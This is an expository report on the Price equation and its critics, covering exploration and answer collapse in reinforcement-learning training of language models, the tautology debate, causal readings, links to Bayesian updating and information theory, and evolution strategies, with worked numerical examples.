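Gai and colleagues propose a bonus only for correct solutions that were rare before training. They report gains of up to 6.7% on a competition benchmark. A bonus for all rare solutions, right or wrong, improved results on a number puzzle with many solutions but worsened them on a set of mathematics problems.

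### Exploration as mutation

In November 2026 Hwang and Hwang calculated how much exploration a model needs to keep several answers alive. They take an answer's reward to be the probability that another sample agrees with it, which is its own frequency. With n possible answers and natural policy gradients, each answer's probability follows

dp/dt = p(p − Σp²) + c(1/n − p).

The first part is the replicator equation. The second part, whose strength is c, moves every answer towards an equal share, as mutation between types would. Biologists have studied equations of this form since the 1980s.

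If one answer has probability M and the others are equally likely, the two parts balance when

c = M(1 − M) × n/(n − 1).

For ten answers, the largest value this can take is 0.278, at M = 1/2. When c is above 0.278, every starting point leads back to equal shares, and the model ends up with no preference. When c is below 0.1, almost every starting point leads to the dominance of whichever answer was ahead at the beginning. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting shares. An answer that leads with 20% will take over unless c is above 0.178, and one that leads with 30% will take over unless c is above 0.233, so a smaller c is enough to prevent collapse early on.

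Mutation of this kind applies equally to all answers and never changes their ranking. It can keep a correct minority answer in the sample, but ranking that answer above the others requires some other signal.

Hwang and Hwang also tested a bonus for rare answers in GRPO with groups of eight. Near collapse, a typical group has seven copies of the leading answer and one other answer. The leading answer gets a reward of 1 for being in the majority, while the other gets a rarity bonus that exceeds the leader's by c × log 7, where c scales the bonus. The rare answer therefore gets the higher total reward if c is above 1/log 7, or 0.514. But if the bonus is added after dividing by the standard deviation, the division roughly triples the majority reward and raises the threshold to 1.55.

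They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 128 mathematics problems, half of which it had answered wrongly by majority vote. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked collapsed onto one answer. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division cut this to at most 2%, while adding the same bonus afterwards left it at 62% to 77%. Adding it before the division also raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts from 56% to 71%, but lowered the chance that a single attempt was correct (pass@1) from 48% to 37%.

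### Answers that share parameters

These equations give each question its own set of probabilities, as if every question were a separate population. In a real language model, all the questions share the same parameters, so a step that raises the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of answers to other questions. Hwang and Hwang saw this when they trained a model on 64 multiple-choice questions. The model mostly settled on the same letter for all of them, and even after it had settled on one letter for a question, it sometimes switched to another.

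This can happen in a model with one parameter. Suppose the parameter sets the log-odds of answering A rather than B on two questions, and each answer starts with probability 1/2. A is correct on the first question and B on the second. The covariance between reward and score is 0.25 on the first question and −0.25 on the second. If the first question appears three times as often as the second in the training data, the average gradient is 0.125, and the model becomes more likely to answer A on both.

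The answer with the lower reward therefore spreads on the second question. Its relative fitness is above one, and the Price equation still describes the change exactly. But the second question's rewards alone don't determine that fitness, because it also depends on the other question and on how the network connects them.

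## The dispute over what an identity can explain, 1995 to 2026

The Price equation holds exactly whether the better or the worse answer spreads, so its critics conclude that it can't explain either result. It still holds if one invents the frequencies and trait values of two populations and matches their types at random. Frank himself called it a "mathematical tautology" in 1995, and as far as he knows he was the first to call it that. He added that other methods can solve any problem it can.

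He meant that the equation restates a known quantity in another form, but the critics meant that it is trivial. In 2012 Matthijs van Veelen, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, and three co-authors compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's quip that to succeed you have to score one more goal than the opponent. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield had written in 2011 that the equation can fool people into thinking they have built a model.

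According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price had hoped to use the equation to test whether variation in human enzymes affects fitness, but it was little help. In August 1973 he told Hamilton that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it didn't separate the pressure of selection from the properties of the population. Van Veelen later developed a very similar complaint in detail.

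### Describing a population and estimating an effect

Van Veelen's first argument, from 2005, is about the word "covariance". In probability theory, a covariance is a property of a random process and depends on how probable each possible outcome is. The covariance in the Price equation summarises only the outcome that occurred.

*The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) gives the example of two parents. One carries a gene and has two offspring, while the other lacks the gene and has none. The covariance between gene and offspring is 1/2 and the variance of the gene is 1/4, so the regression slope is 2. This doesn't show that the gene adds two offspring, because if it had no effect and each offspring were equally likely to come from either parent, the carrier would still have both a quarter of the time.

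Frank replies that Price was explicitly describing whole populations, so there is no sample and nothing to estimate. Van Veelen answers with a thought experiment about a genetic disorder that affects one baby in a million. Doctors who had followed every affected baby born in Britain from 2000 to 2005 would have complete records but only a few cases, so they couldn't tell a new patient's parents much about the chance of survival.

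Frank and van Veelen are answering different questions. The covariance correctly measures how much changing frequencies altered the average, even when those changes are due to chance. It is unreliable only when someone uses it to infer what a gene does. A referee of the 2025 paper suggested the same distinction. The referee also objected to van Veelen's term "sample covariance", which normally means a sum divided by n − 1 instead of n. With two parents, dividing by n − 1 would double the covariance from 1/2 to 1. Van Veelen accepted the correction and changed the wording.

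### Slopes that depend on the fitted formula

His second argument applies even when chance plays no part. The three heights of plant, 0, 1 and 2 centimetres above the mark, leave 1, 2 and 4 offspring. A straight line fits these numbers imperfectly, but the curve U = 1 + ½θ + ½θ² fits them exactly. Each formula gives its own version of the selection term, here multiplied by mean fitness:

ŪΔθ̄ = b Var(θ) for the line,

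ŪΔθ̄ = b₁ Var(θ) + b₂ Cov(θ, θ²) for the curve.

The line gives 16/11 × 11/16 = 1, and the curve gives 0.5 × 0.6875 + 0.5 × 1.3125 = 1. Dividing either result by the mean fitness of 2 gives a rise in average height of 0.5. But the coefficient of height is about 1.45 for the line and 0.5 for the curve. Two more rounds of selection make the difference between the formulas clearer.

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
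|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of offspring | 2 | 2.75 | 3.36 |
| Variance of height | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.413 |
| Slope of the line | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.64 |
| Coefficients of the curve | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Rise in average height | 0.5 | 0.386 | 0.201 |

A plant of a given height leaves the same number of offspring in every round, yet the slope of the line keeps changing because it mixes the effect of height with the make-up of the population. Price had complained to Hamilton about this mixing. Van Veelen calls the problem misspecification, meaning the formula has the wrong shape. The curve passes his test easily because a curve of this kind can fit any three points. If there were also plants 3 centimetres above the mark, with eight offspring each, the curve would predict seven and its coefficients would start to change too.

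Van Veelen also simulated 27,500 parents with trait values from 0 to 1. The expected number of offspring was one plus the square of the trait, so the true coefficients were 0 for the trait and 1 for its square. Fitting a straight line gave the trait a coefficient of 0.984. Adding a squared term to the formula gave coefficients of 0.040 and 0.944, close to the true values. Both formulas reproduced the change in the average trait value exactly.

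Gardner is therefore right that the slope times the variance equals the covariance however badly the line fits, but this gives no reason to prefer the line. In *The problem with the price equation* (2020), van Veelen argued that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless. As a remedy, his 2025 paper proposes that biologists use the usual statistical tests to choose among many Price equations, one for every formula that includes a constant and a linear term.

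The choice matters for Hamilton's rule, under which helping spreads if rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Suppose animals meet in pairs with a relatedness of 1/4. Helping costs the helper 1 unit of fitness and gives its partner 1 unit, and if both help, each gains 1 more. Helping then spreads only when more than two-thirds of the animals already help.

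Biologists who define costs and benefits by fitting a straight-line formula can keep the classic rule, which then always gives the right direction of selection. But the fitted cost falls from 0.74 when a tenth of the animals help to 0.26 when nine-tenths do, although the actual cost to a helper is always 1. The fitted benefit rises from 1.26 to 1.74 over the same range. Van Veelen prefers a rule that the biologist David Queller proposed in 1985, which keeps the costs and benefits fixed by adding a separate term for the joint gain.

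Van Veelen also points out that no population could violate the classic rule if regression defines its costs and benefits. A 2014 review covered 12 studies that explicitly tested the rule, and he thinks all of them tried to test something that couldn't fail. One referee rejected his paper, arguing that Hamilton's rule is already exact. Van Veelen had never denied this, and another referee agreed with him that the objection missed the point.

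### Why one step doesn't give the next

Critics also object that the equation covers only one step. It gives the first rise of 0.5 centimetres but not the later rises of 0.386 and 0.201. A dynamically sufficient description would contain enough information to calculate each successive step.

The average and variance of height are not enough for this. The variance is 11/16 in both of the first two rounds, but the average rises less in the second. Even in the first round, the rise can differ between populations with the same average and variance. Suppose that in another population, five of every 12 plants are level with the mark, six are 1 centimetre above it and one is 3 centimetres above it. The average is again 0.75 and the variance 11/16. If fitness doubles with each centimetre, as before, the average rises by 0.69 instead of 0.5, largely because the tallest plant leaves eight offspring.

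Calculating all three rises requires the frequency of each height and the number of offspring each leaves. The calculation also assumes that the offspring numbers stay the same and that offspring are as tall as their parents. The frequencies are then (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) after the first round, (1/11, 2/11, 8/11) after the second and (1/37, 4/37, 32/37) after the third, and the averages follow from them.

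Frank argued in 1995 that dynamic sufficiency is a property of the assumptions used with the Price equation, not of the equation itself. Any other method that starts from the same assumptions can predict exactly as far ahead. Van Veelen and his co-authors took the same position in 2012, and Frank complained that they had presented his argument as a correction of his views.

Van Veelen adds that biologists often mistake a changing slope for dynamic insufficiency. The plants' slope changes because a line is the wrong formula, but the full list of frequencies and offspring numbers is still enough to calculate every later round. A model of helping would be dynamically insufficient if it specified how an animal's fitness depends on its partner but not how animals pair up in the next generation.

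### What an exact split is good for

Frank's main defence is that much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in different ways. The Laplace transform, for example, rewrites a function in a form that often turns a differential equation into ordinary algebra. Analysis of variance splits the total variation in a data set into parts. Scientists use both because they simplify calculations or reveal connections, though neither makes predictions. Demographers use an even simpler identity, in which the change in a country's population equals births minus deaths plus arrivals minus departures. It includes every way the population can change, but it doesn't predict next year's births.

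Frank thinks the Price equation is most valuable for showing which details don't matter. Populations with very different traits and changes in frequency undergo the same amount of selection if Δq·θ is the same. He concedes that the equation is the wrong tool for many problems. He also doesn't present his later force–metric–bias law as an empirical hypothesis.

Gardner replies to the football joke that a child new to the game needs to be told to score more goals than the other side, even if a professional learns nothing from it. He argues that the equation likewise defines selection, which a model of one particular case can't do. The definition shows, for example, that selection doesn't require competition for resources. If one strain of bacteria doubles every hour and another every two hours, with unlimited food, the faster strain goes from half of the total to two-thirds in two hours.

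A shared definition can also show when two theories are the same. Selection among relatives and selection among groups were the same calculation in Hamilton's sex-ratio result. Gardner argues that this holds for altruism in general because the two theories divide the same covariance in different ways, and that much of the long dispute between them therefore had no substance. Van Veelen and his co-authors rejected that equivalence in 2012. The algebra supports Gardner on the totals, but two formulas with the same total can still imply different causes, as they did for the plants.

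The philosopher Victor Luque defended the equation in 2017 as unifying evolutionary theory. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* describes this kind of unification, in which several standard theorems follow from the equation, including Fisher's, although its derivation is still under discussion. The paper also connects the equation with what the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called symbolic generalizations. Kuhn's example was Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. A physicist can't predict anything from the law alone, but can put in the force on a falling stone to get one equation and the force on a pendulum to get another.

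The breeder's equation is an example from biology. It predicts that the response to selection equals the selection term times the heritability, which is the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on. To derive it from the Price equation, Frank divides the trait into a part that offspring inherit and a part they don't, and assumes nothing else changes between generations. If the plants' heritability were 0.4 and the selection term 0.5, the predicted rise would be 0.2 centimetres.

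Breeders can be wrong about the 0.2, but the Price equation would be exact whatever rise they measured. The equation does unify many models, since they can be derived from the same algebra, but their predictions come from the assumptions added in deriving them. Newton's law is also less empty than the comparison suggests. Once physicists have an independent formula for a force, a body's measured acceleration can contradict their prediction, whereas no measurement could contradict the Price equation.

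### When the terms are separate causes

Biologists often treat the selection term as the effect of one process and the transmission term as the effect of another. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* (Okasha and Otsuka, 2020) examines when this is legitimate. One obstacle is a common cause, such as good soil that makes plants tall and also feeds their seeds:

height ← soil → offspring

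Suppose half of a plant population grows on rich soil, where each plant leaves three offspring, and half on poor soil, where each leaves one. Three-quarters of the plants on rich soil and a quarter of those on poor soil are 1 centimetre above the mark, and the rest are level with it. Height has no effect on the number of offspring. The average height is 0.5 and E(wθ) is 0.625, so the selection term is 0.125. Within each soil, the covariance is zero.

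If the seedlings take root beside their parents, three-quarters of the new plants grow on rich soil. The average height rises to 0.625 and the transmission term is zero, just as if being tall had helped the plants reproduce. If the wind instead scatters the seedlings evenly over both soils, the selection term is the same, but the transmission term is −0.125 and the average stays at 0.5.

A gardener could test whether height matters by trimming all the plants to the same height. If height were the cause, the plants would then leave equal numbers of offspring. In this example, the plants on rich soil would still leave three each and the others one. The label in Soubki and colleagues' training experiment was like height, because it varied with reward without affecting it.

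Okasha and Otsuka find the same problem in the version of the equation for groups. If faster deer are more likely to survive, herds with many fast deer do better and the covariance between groups is positive, even if each deer's survival depends only on its own speed. Under Gardner's definition, this covariance is selection between groups. Okasha and Otsuka object that this blurs the distinction between traits that evolved because they help the group and traits that help it only incidentally.

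Even when height does cause fitness, the differences made by selection and by shrinkage may also fail to add up to the total change. When only the tall lineage of the original plants shrank by 0.1 centimetres, the average rose by 0.45. Without the shrinkage it would have risen by 0.5, so shrinkage made a difference of −0.05. If all plants had left equally many offspring, the average would have fallen by 0.025, so selection made a difference of 0.475. The two differences add up to 0.425, which is less than the actual rise of 0.45.

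The discrepancy of −0.025 is Cov(w, Δθ), which Price's split puts in the transmission term. Both differences include it, so they add up to the total change only when it is zero, meaning that fitter parents don't differ from the rest in how much their offspring change. The calculation also requires a value of Δθ for parents that left no offspring. Price set it to zero, while Okasha and Otsuka prefer the change that would have occurred if those parents had reproduced, which nobody can observe.

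They conclude that the equation can't show causes without a separate causal model. In their basic model, a parent's trait affects both its fitness and its offspring's trait:

fitness ← parent's trait → offspring's trait

If no other factor affects both selection and transmission, one can imagine removing the differences in fitness without disturbing inheritance. But a gene could make its carriers more fertile and also lead them into a radioactive area, where they are more likely to die and their genes mutate more. Keeping the animals out would change both selection and transmission, so neither term of the Price equation would isolate a single cause.

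In June 2026 the philosopher Clark Glymour published a critique, *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation* (Glymour, 2026). He argues that Okasha and Otsuka give reasons to expect hidden common causes, which make the effects impossible to estimate, and then ignore them for the sake of "simplicity". They do assume at one point, for simplicity, that there are no hidden common causes. The soil example supports Glymour, because a botanist who recorded only heights and offspring could not tell that soil was the cause. But Okasha and Otsuka present their causal model as a hypothesis that could be false, so the assumption can at least be tested.

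Glymour also considers their use of imagined populations poorly justified. There is more than one way to remove selection from a population, and they choose to make all fitnesses equal because they regard this as the smallest change. He prefers to take partial derivatives of the right-hand side of the equation, an approach close to the chain-rule method in Frank's 2026 article on causal attribution. For the original plants, the derivative of the selection term with respect to the height of the tall type is Δq, or 1/4. Making the tall plants 0.1 centimetres taller would therefore add 0.025 to the term.

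This avoids having to imagine a population without selection, but it treats the tall plants' number of offspring as fixed while their height changes. That would be correct if soil caused both height and number of offspring, but wrong if taller plants leave more seeds because they get more light.

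## Bayesian updating and information gain, 2009 to 2026

In 2009, two researchers independently pointed out that Bayes's rule has the same form as the standard equation for selection over one generation. The statistician Cosma Shalizi did so in an appendix to a paper on the long-run behaviour of Bayesian updating, and Marc Harper did so in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*. In this report's notation, the two rules are

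q′ = q × U/Ū,

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H)/P(E),

where H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. The plants and the mechanic from the first section show how the parts correspond.

| Selection | Plants | Bayes's rule | Mechanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, q | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Prior, P(H) | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Raw fitness, U | 1, 2, 4 | Likelihood, P(E\|H) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 |
| Mean fitness, Ū | 2 | Overall probability of the evidence, P(E) | 0.4 |
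| Relative fitness, w | 1/2, 1, 2 | Likelihood divided by P(E) | 1/2, 1, 2 |
| New frequency, q′ | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | Posterior, P(H\|E) | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

In *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, Frank (2012) thought the comparison, as it then stood, offered "little more than a match of labels". But each field had already gained something from it.

### When every hypothesis is false

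Statisticians already knew many conditions under which updating leads to the truth, provided the truth is among the hypotheses. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, studied what happens when it isn't. He found his results by thinking of hypotheses as competing types, but proved them with ordinary statistical methods.

Growth multiplies over generations, so the type with the highest average log fitness wins in the long run. A plant that leaves 4 offspring in wet years and 0.5 in dry ones averages 2.25, but its numbers only double over one wet year and one dry year. A plant that always leaves 1.6 offspring multiplies 2.56-fold over the same two years.

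For a hypothesis, the counterpart is the average log-likelihood per observation. The amount by which it falls short of the truth's own average is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For any two distributions p and r,

KL(p‖r) = Σ p log(p/r).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise, and it is measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. Shalizi proves that, under certain conditions, a hypothesis loses probability exponentially if its divergence from the truth is larger than the smallest among the available hypotheses.

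Suppose the mechanic's engine has no worn bearings but has a loose belt that makes it knock on half of its starts. The hypotheses of no, one and two worn bearings predict knocks on 20%, 40% and 80% of starts, so they diverge from the truth by 0.32, 0.03 and 0.32 bits per start. After 50 starts with 25 knocks, one worn bearing is about 12,600 times as probable as none and 25,000 times as probable as two. The mechanic becomes almost certain that one bearing is worn, which is false, because that hypothesis has the smallest divergence of the three.

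A mixture with a weight of three quarters on "one bearing" and one quarter on "two bearings" would have predicted better, because it predicts knocks on exactly half of the starts. Updating, however, eliminates "two bearings". Shalizi notes that averaging the predictions of several wrong models can help if they make different mistakes, so keeping more than one can be an advantage.

In his own example, a process produces 0s and 1s, and the 1s always come in blocks of even length. Each hypothesis predicts the next digit from a limited number of past digits. Using more digits always allows a better fit, so every hypothesis eventually loses weight to others that use more. The averaged predictions still converge on the true probabilities, even though every hypothesis wrongly allows a single 1 between two 0s.

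Shalizi's theorems cover only long-run behavior, and they require the prior not to give too much weight to hypotheses whose average log-likelihood converges slowly. This condition also depends on the process that produces the data, so knowing the prior is not enough to check it.

### The distance to the winner

Harper brought the KL divergence from inference to evolution. He used it to measure how far a population is from its eventual stable state, and called this distance the potential information. If a single type eventually takes over, the potential information is −log₂ q, where q is that type's current frequency. The tall plants' share goes from 1/4 to 1/2, 8/11 and 32/37 over three rounds of selection, so the potential information falls from 2 bits to 1, 0.46 and 0.21. With fixed scores it falls in every round, because the fittest type's relative fitness stays above one until it has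 taken over.

The stable state can also be a mixture of types. Harper proves that in continuous time the distance falls whenever the population is near a mixture that resists invasion by small numbers of other types. His proof for discrete generations applies Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of logarithms, in the wrong direction.

Large steps can overshoot. Suppose two types each do better when rare, and each individual leaves offspring in proportion to the cube of the other type's share, so that an even split is stable. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the numbers of offspring per individual are in the ratio 8 to 27. The new shares are 31% and 69%, and the distance from an even split has grown from 0.03 to 0.12 bits.

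Bayesian updating approaches the truth less steadily than selection with fixed scores, because the evidence varies. If the engine has two worn bearings, a knock reduces the mechanic's distance from the truth from 2 bits to 1. But the engine starts silently 20% of the time, and silence increases the distance to 3.58 bits. The average distance after one start is 1.52 bits, down from 2. Shalizi describes updating as selection without new variation in a fluctuating environment.

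### Selection measured in bits

Frank's 2012 paper derives a measure of information from the Price equation by using the logarithm of fitness as the trait. Since w = q′/q, the selection term is

Δq·log w = Σ (q′ − q) log(q′/q)

= Σ q′ log(q′/q) + Σ q log(q/q′)

= KL(q′‖q) + KL(q‖q′).

This sum is the Jeffreys divergence, J. Using raw fitness instead of w gives the same result, because it adds the same constant to every type's log fitness.

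Both divergences are 0.25 bits for the plants, which can be understood as the extra length of a code. Suppose a botanist records each plant in binary digits, writing 0 for short, 10 for middling and 11 for tall. This code suits the original population, where it averages 1.5 digits per plant. In the new population it averages 1.75, while a code that gives the single digit to tall plants averages 1.5. The old code therefore uses 0.25 more digits per plant than the new one, which is KL(q′‖q). Using the new code on the old population adds the same amount, which is KL(q‖q′).

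Bayesian statisticians usually call KL(q′‖q) the information gained from the evidence, but gaining information in this sense doesn't always reduce uncertainty. The knock leaves the mechanic as uncertain as before about the number of worn bearings. It only rearranges the same three probabilities, so the best code for that number still takes 1.5 binary digits on average.

The two divergences are equal here for the same reason, but they usually differ. In the second round of selection they are 0.18 and 0.21 bits, and their sum, J, is 0.386 bits. Average height also rose by 0.386 centimetres in that round, and by 0.5 centimetres in the first, when J was 0.5 bits. The figures match because the number of offspring doubles with each centimetre, so height is the base-2 logarithm of fitness.

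With natural logarithms, J for the first round is 0.347, which is close to the variance in relative fitness, 0.375. The two formulas are

J = Σ q(w − 1) log w,

Var(w) = Σ q(w − 1)².

J and the variance differ only in that J uses log w where the variance uses w − 1, and these are nearly equal when w is close to one. For the tall plants log w is 0.69 and w − 1 is 1, while for the short plants they are −0.69 and −0.5, so the differences partly cancel. If each extra centimetre added only 10% to the number of offspring, J would be 0.00636 and the variance 0.00648. For small steps, both are the squared Fisher–Rao length of the change.

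Frank argues that biologists should read the variance in Fisher's theorem as a stand-in for information. He acknowledges that the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either reading.

### What the information is about

*Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information* (Frank, 2009) describes reproduction as a kind of measurement. Individuals with different traits meet the same environment, and differences in their success change the trait frequencies in the population. Only part of that change passes to the next generation, because offspring don't inherit everything that made their parents succeed.

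B. Roy Frieden and two colleagues had concluded in 2001 that the changing frequencies carry information about time. Frank thought the frequencies carry information about the total pressure for change, which is the strength of selection multiplied by its duration, so strong selection for one year and weaker selection for ten can produce the same frequencies. He left open whether the link with Fisher information was more than an interesting analogy.

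By 2012, he was arguing that selection makes populations accumulate information about their environment. But the formula for J contains only frequencies. If hail had reduced the short plants' share by chance, J would still be 0.5 bits, although we would learn nothing from the change about the advantages of height.

Frank accepts that the measure does not capture meaning, and tries to supply it by relating bits to a trait. If heights follow a bell curve whose variance v stays the same while selection moves the mean by Δμ, then J = (Δμ)²/v in natural units. The trait identifies what changed, but the amount of information still depends on how variable the population was. A rise of 1 centimetre gives a J of 1 if the variance is 1 square centimetre, but only 0.25 if the variance is 4.

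The bits also don't measure useful design. When tall plants go from a quarter of the population to all of it, KL(q′‖q) for the whole change is 2 bits, whether they differ from the short plants by one gene or ten thousand. If every short plant died without offspring in a single year, J would be infinite, because KL(q‖q′) is infinite when a type disappears.

Selection can also gain bits in every round without any lasting change in the population. Suppose that after the first round the weather changes and the scores become 4, 2 and 1 instead of 1, 2 and 4. Selection then returns the frequencies to their starting values of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and J is again 0.5 bits, which makes a total gain of 1 bit over the two rounds. Frank's full equation accounts for this with an environment term, which is −0.5 bits when the weather changes. He points out that at equilibrium the gain from selection must equal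 the loss from everything else.

### Is selection a form of inference?

Campbell (2016) makes the strongest claim. In *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, he argues that any process involving a Bayesian update is Bayesian inference by definition, so natural selection is too.

That definition is too broad. If a rock contains three radioactive isotopes in the proportions 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and 20%, 40% and 80% of them respectively survive the next thousand years, the surviving atoms will be in the proportions 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The arithmetic is the same as the mechanic's, but radioactive decay isn't inference. Shalizi himself claimed only that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, which allows for other processes that follow it without being inference.

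The selection equation is also more general than Bayes's rule, as *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) notes, because fitness can depend on the whole population. For example, tall plants may each leave fewer offspring as they become common and shade one another. In Bayes's rule, the likelihood of the evidence under a hypothesis doesn't depend on how probable the hypothesis is thought to be, so a mechanic's growing suspicion of two worn bearings doesn't change how likely they are to cause a knock.

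*Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* shows that making fitness depend on the rest of the population generally stops the frequencies from matching the correct posterior. This isn't always a disadvantage. In a simple tracking problem where the model of the moving object is biased, the settings that minimised the long-run error while correctly estimating the size of that error usually made fitness depend on the population.

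Another objection is that the exact match requires an infinite population. Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022) answer it in *Bayes and Darwin* by matching finite populations to particle filters, programs that approximate Bayesian updating with a limited number of guesses. The mechanic could do this with 16 cards, writing "none" on eight, "one" on four and "two" on four. After a knock, he would make a new set of 16 by copying cards at random, with each card's chance of being copied proportional to its likelihood. On average, the new set would have four "none" cards, four "one" cards and eight "two" cards.

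The Wright–Fisher model chooses parents in the same way, so genetic drift corresponds to the filter's sampling error. With only four cards, two of them saying "none", the chance of losing "two" is 1/16, even though the knock supports that hypothesis most. Czégel and colleagues suggest that the frequencies of types can encode regularities in a changing environment and so help to predict future conditions. *From Bayes to Darwin* (Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, describes a model in which Darwinian evolution emerges among units when selection favours groups of these units that make accurate inferences.

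Neither rule can add a missing hypothesis or type, so the mechanic will never suspect the loose belt. Populations get new types by mutation, which has no counterpart in Bayes's rule itself. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* matches mutation to the prediction step in tracking, which allows for changes in the hidden quantity between observations. The mechanic would use this step to allow for a bearing wearing out between starts. But the step describes how the engine might change, while mutations are copying errors that need not resemble any change in the environment.

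### Mutations as natural experiments

In *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026), Jacopo Iacovacci proposes replacing the Bayesian comparison because he considers mutation central to evolution. He treats each mutation as a natural experiment in which the mutant offspring is the treated subject and its parent is the control, since the two share an environment and all their other genes. The difference in their fitness over the same period estimates the mutation's effect.

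A single pair is weak evidence because luck also affects how many offspring each organism leaves, so he averages over many pairs with the same mutation. This average measures a causal effect only if mutations occur regardless of whether they help and one organism's fitness does not depend on the others'.

His equation for the change in mean fitness is

ΔŪ = Var(U)/Ū + E(Uτ)/Ū,

where τ is the average effect of mutation on the fitness of a type's offspring, including offspring that don't mutate. For the plants, the first term is 0.75. Suppose a tenth of the tall plants' offspring mutate and become middling. Each of these mutations lowers fitness from 4 to 2, so τ is −0.2 for tall plants and zero for the rest. The second term is then (1/4 × 4 × −0.2)/2 = −0.1, and mean fitness rises from 2 to 2.65 instead of 2.75.

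Iacovacci points out that this is the Price equation with fitness as the trait. His assumptions turn the transmission term into a causal effect, which meets Okasha and Otsuka's demand for a separate causal model. But he restricts the theory to asexual organisms with one copy of each gene in an unchanging environment, and it would not cover plants that shade one another.

The word "inference" is as debatable here as in the Bayesian case. A biologist can infer what a mutation does by comparing mutants with their parents, but selection only changes how common the mutants are. That change can also misrepresent the mutation's effect, since a beneficial mutation disappears if its first carrier happens to die before reproducing.

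### Strategies as hypotheses

Likelihoods are constrained in a way that fitness is not, because the probabilities a hypothesis gives to all possible observations must sum to 1. The hypothesis of two worn bearings gives a knock a probability of 0.8, so it must give silence 0.2. No hypothesis can therefore give every possible observation a higher probability than its rival does, but one type of plant can leave more offspring than another in every kind of weather.

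In October 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed how this constraint affects games. They model a player who plans by simulating both sides of a game. The probabilities of the player's actions follow the replicator equation. They ask whether each action can represent a hypothesis about the opponent, with its payoffs as log-likelihoods.

Payoffs in a game can sometimes be treated as log probabilities. Suppose two friends each choose between two cafés, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Choosing the first café corresponds to the hypothesis that the other person will go there with probability 0.73. Choosing the second corresponds to the hypothesis that the other person will go to the first with probability 0.27. The natural logarithms of 0.73 and 0.27 differ by about 1, as the payoffs do, and only differences between payoffs matter.

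The Bayesian reading fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating might have a payoff of 3 if the other player cooperates and 0 if they defect, while defecting has payoffs of 5 and 1. Defecting has the higher payoff in both cases, so its hypothesis would have to give a higher probability to both of the opponent's actions, which is impossible because each hypothesis's probabilities must add up to one. For a player with two actions, the reading fails only when one action is better in every case. For a player with three or more, it can fail even when no action is better in every case, and it almost always fails if the opponent has fewer actions than the player.

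In 2005, Nihat Ay and Ionas Erb introduced another kind of payoff, which allows a Bayesian reading of every game. It treats the ordinary payoffs as predicted counts of the opponent's moves. Cooperating becomes the prediction that the opponent will cooperate three times and never defect, and defecting becomes the prediction that the opponent will cooperate five times and defect once. If the opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the likelihoods are (1/2)³ = 1/8 for cooperating and (1/2)⁶ = 1/64 for defecting, so cooperating gains probability.

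The players in this model end up cooperating because larger payoffs stand for longer lists of predicted events, and longer lists are less likely to come true. Cooperation has not become more profitable, and the same scoring makes players defect in games where cooperating always gives a larger payoff.

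## Evolution strategies and Robertson's theorem, 1966 to 2026

In 1966, four years before Price's first paper on selection, the geneticist Alan Robertson published a mathematical model of culling in dairy herds. Farmers cull cows for low milk yield, but also for illness, infertility and old age, so it is hard to say which trait they are selecting. Without needing to identify that trait, Robertson showed that any trait's response to selection equals its genetic covariance with fitness. Geneticists call this the secondary theorem of natural selection. If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance is a variance and the result is Fisher's theorem.

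Price's selection term uses the covariance between fitness and the trait itself, rather than the genetic part of the trait. Suppose half of a herd has genes for high yield and half has genes for low yield, and half of each group gets good feed. Genes and feed each raise or lower a cow's yield by 100 litres relative to the average. If farmers cull by yield alone, so that relative fitness rises by 0.2 for every 100 litres, the covariance between fitness and yield is 40 litres. The covariance between fitness and the genetic part of yield is 20 litres, and the next generation's average yield rises by that amount if the bulls undergo the same selection.

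Now suppose that farmers ignore yield, but well-fed cows stay healthy and leave more daughters, with a relative fitness of 1.2 against 0.8 for the others. The plain covariance is 20 litres and the genetic covariance is zero. The daughters yield no more than the previous generation, because they don't inherit the feed. In the Price equation, a transmission term of −20 litres cancels the selection term. Half of the variation in yield is genetic, so the breeder's equation would halve the selection term and wrongly predict a gain of 10 litres.

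A computer program can copy a list of parameters exactly, so the two covariances are equal for programs. Grimmer uses the theorem in this setting.

### How an evolution strategy works

Engineers began to use selection to search for good designs at about the same time. In 1965 Ingo Rechenberg described a method that makes one random variant of a design and keeps whichever of the two is better. He and others developed this into a family of methods called evolution strategies, most of which now use many variants at once. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, use a simple version:

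1. Start with a list of parameters, θ, called the centre.
2. Draw N lists of random numbers, ε, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiply each list by a small number σ and add it to the centre to get a variant.
3. Run every variant on the task and record its score.
4. Convert each score to a z-score, Z, the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the average.
5. Move the centre by Δθ = αE(Zε), where E averages over the variants and α sets the step size. Then discard the variants and repeat.

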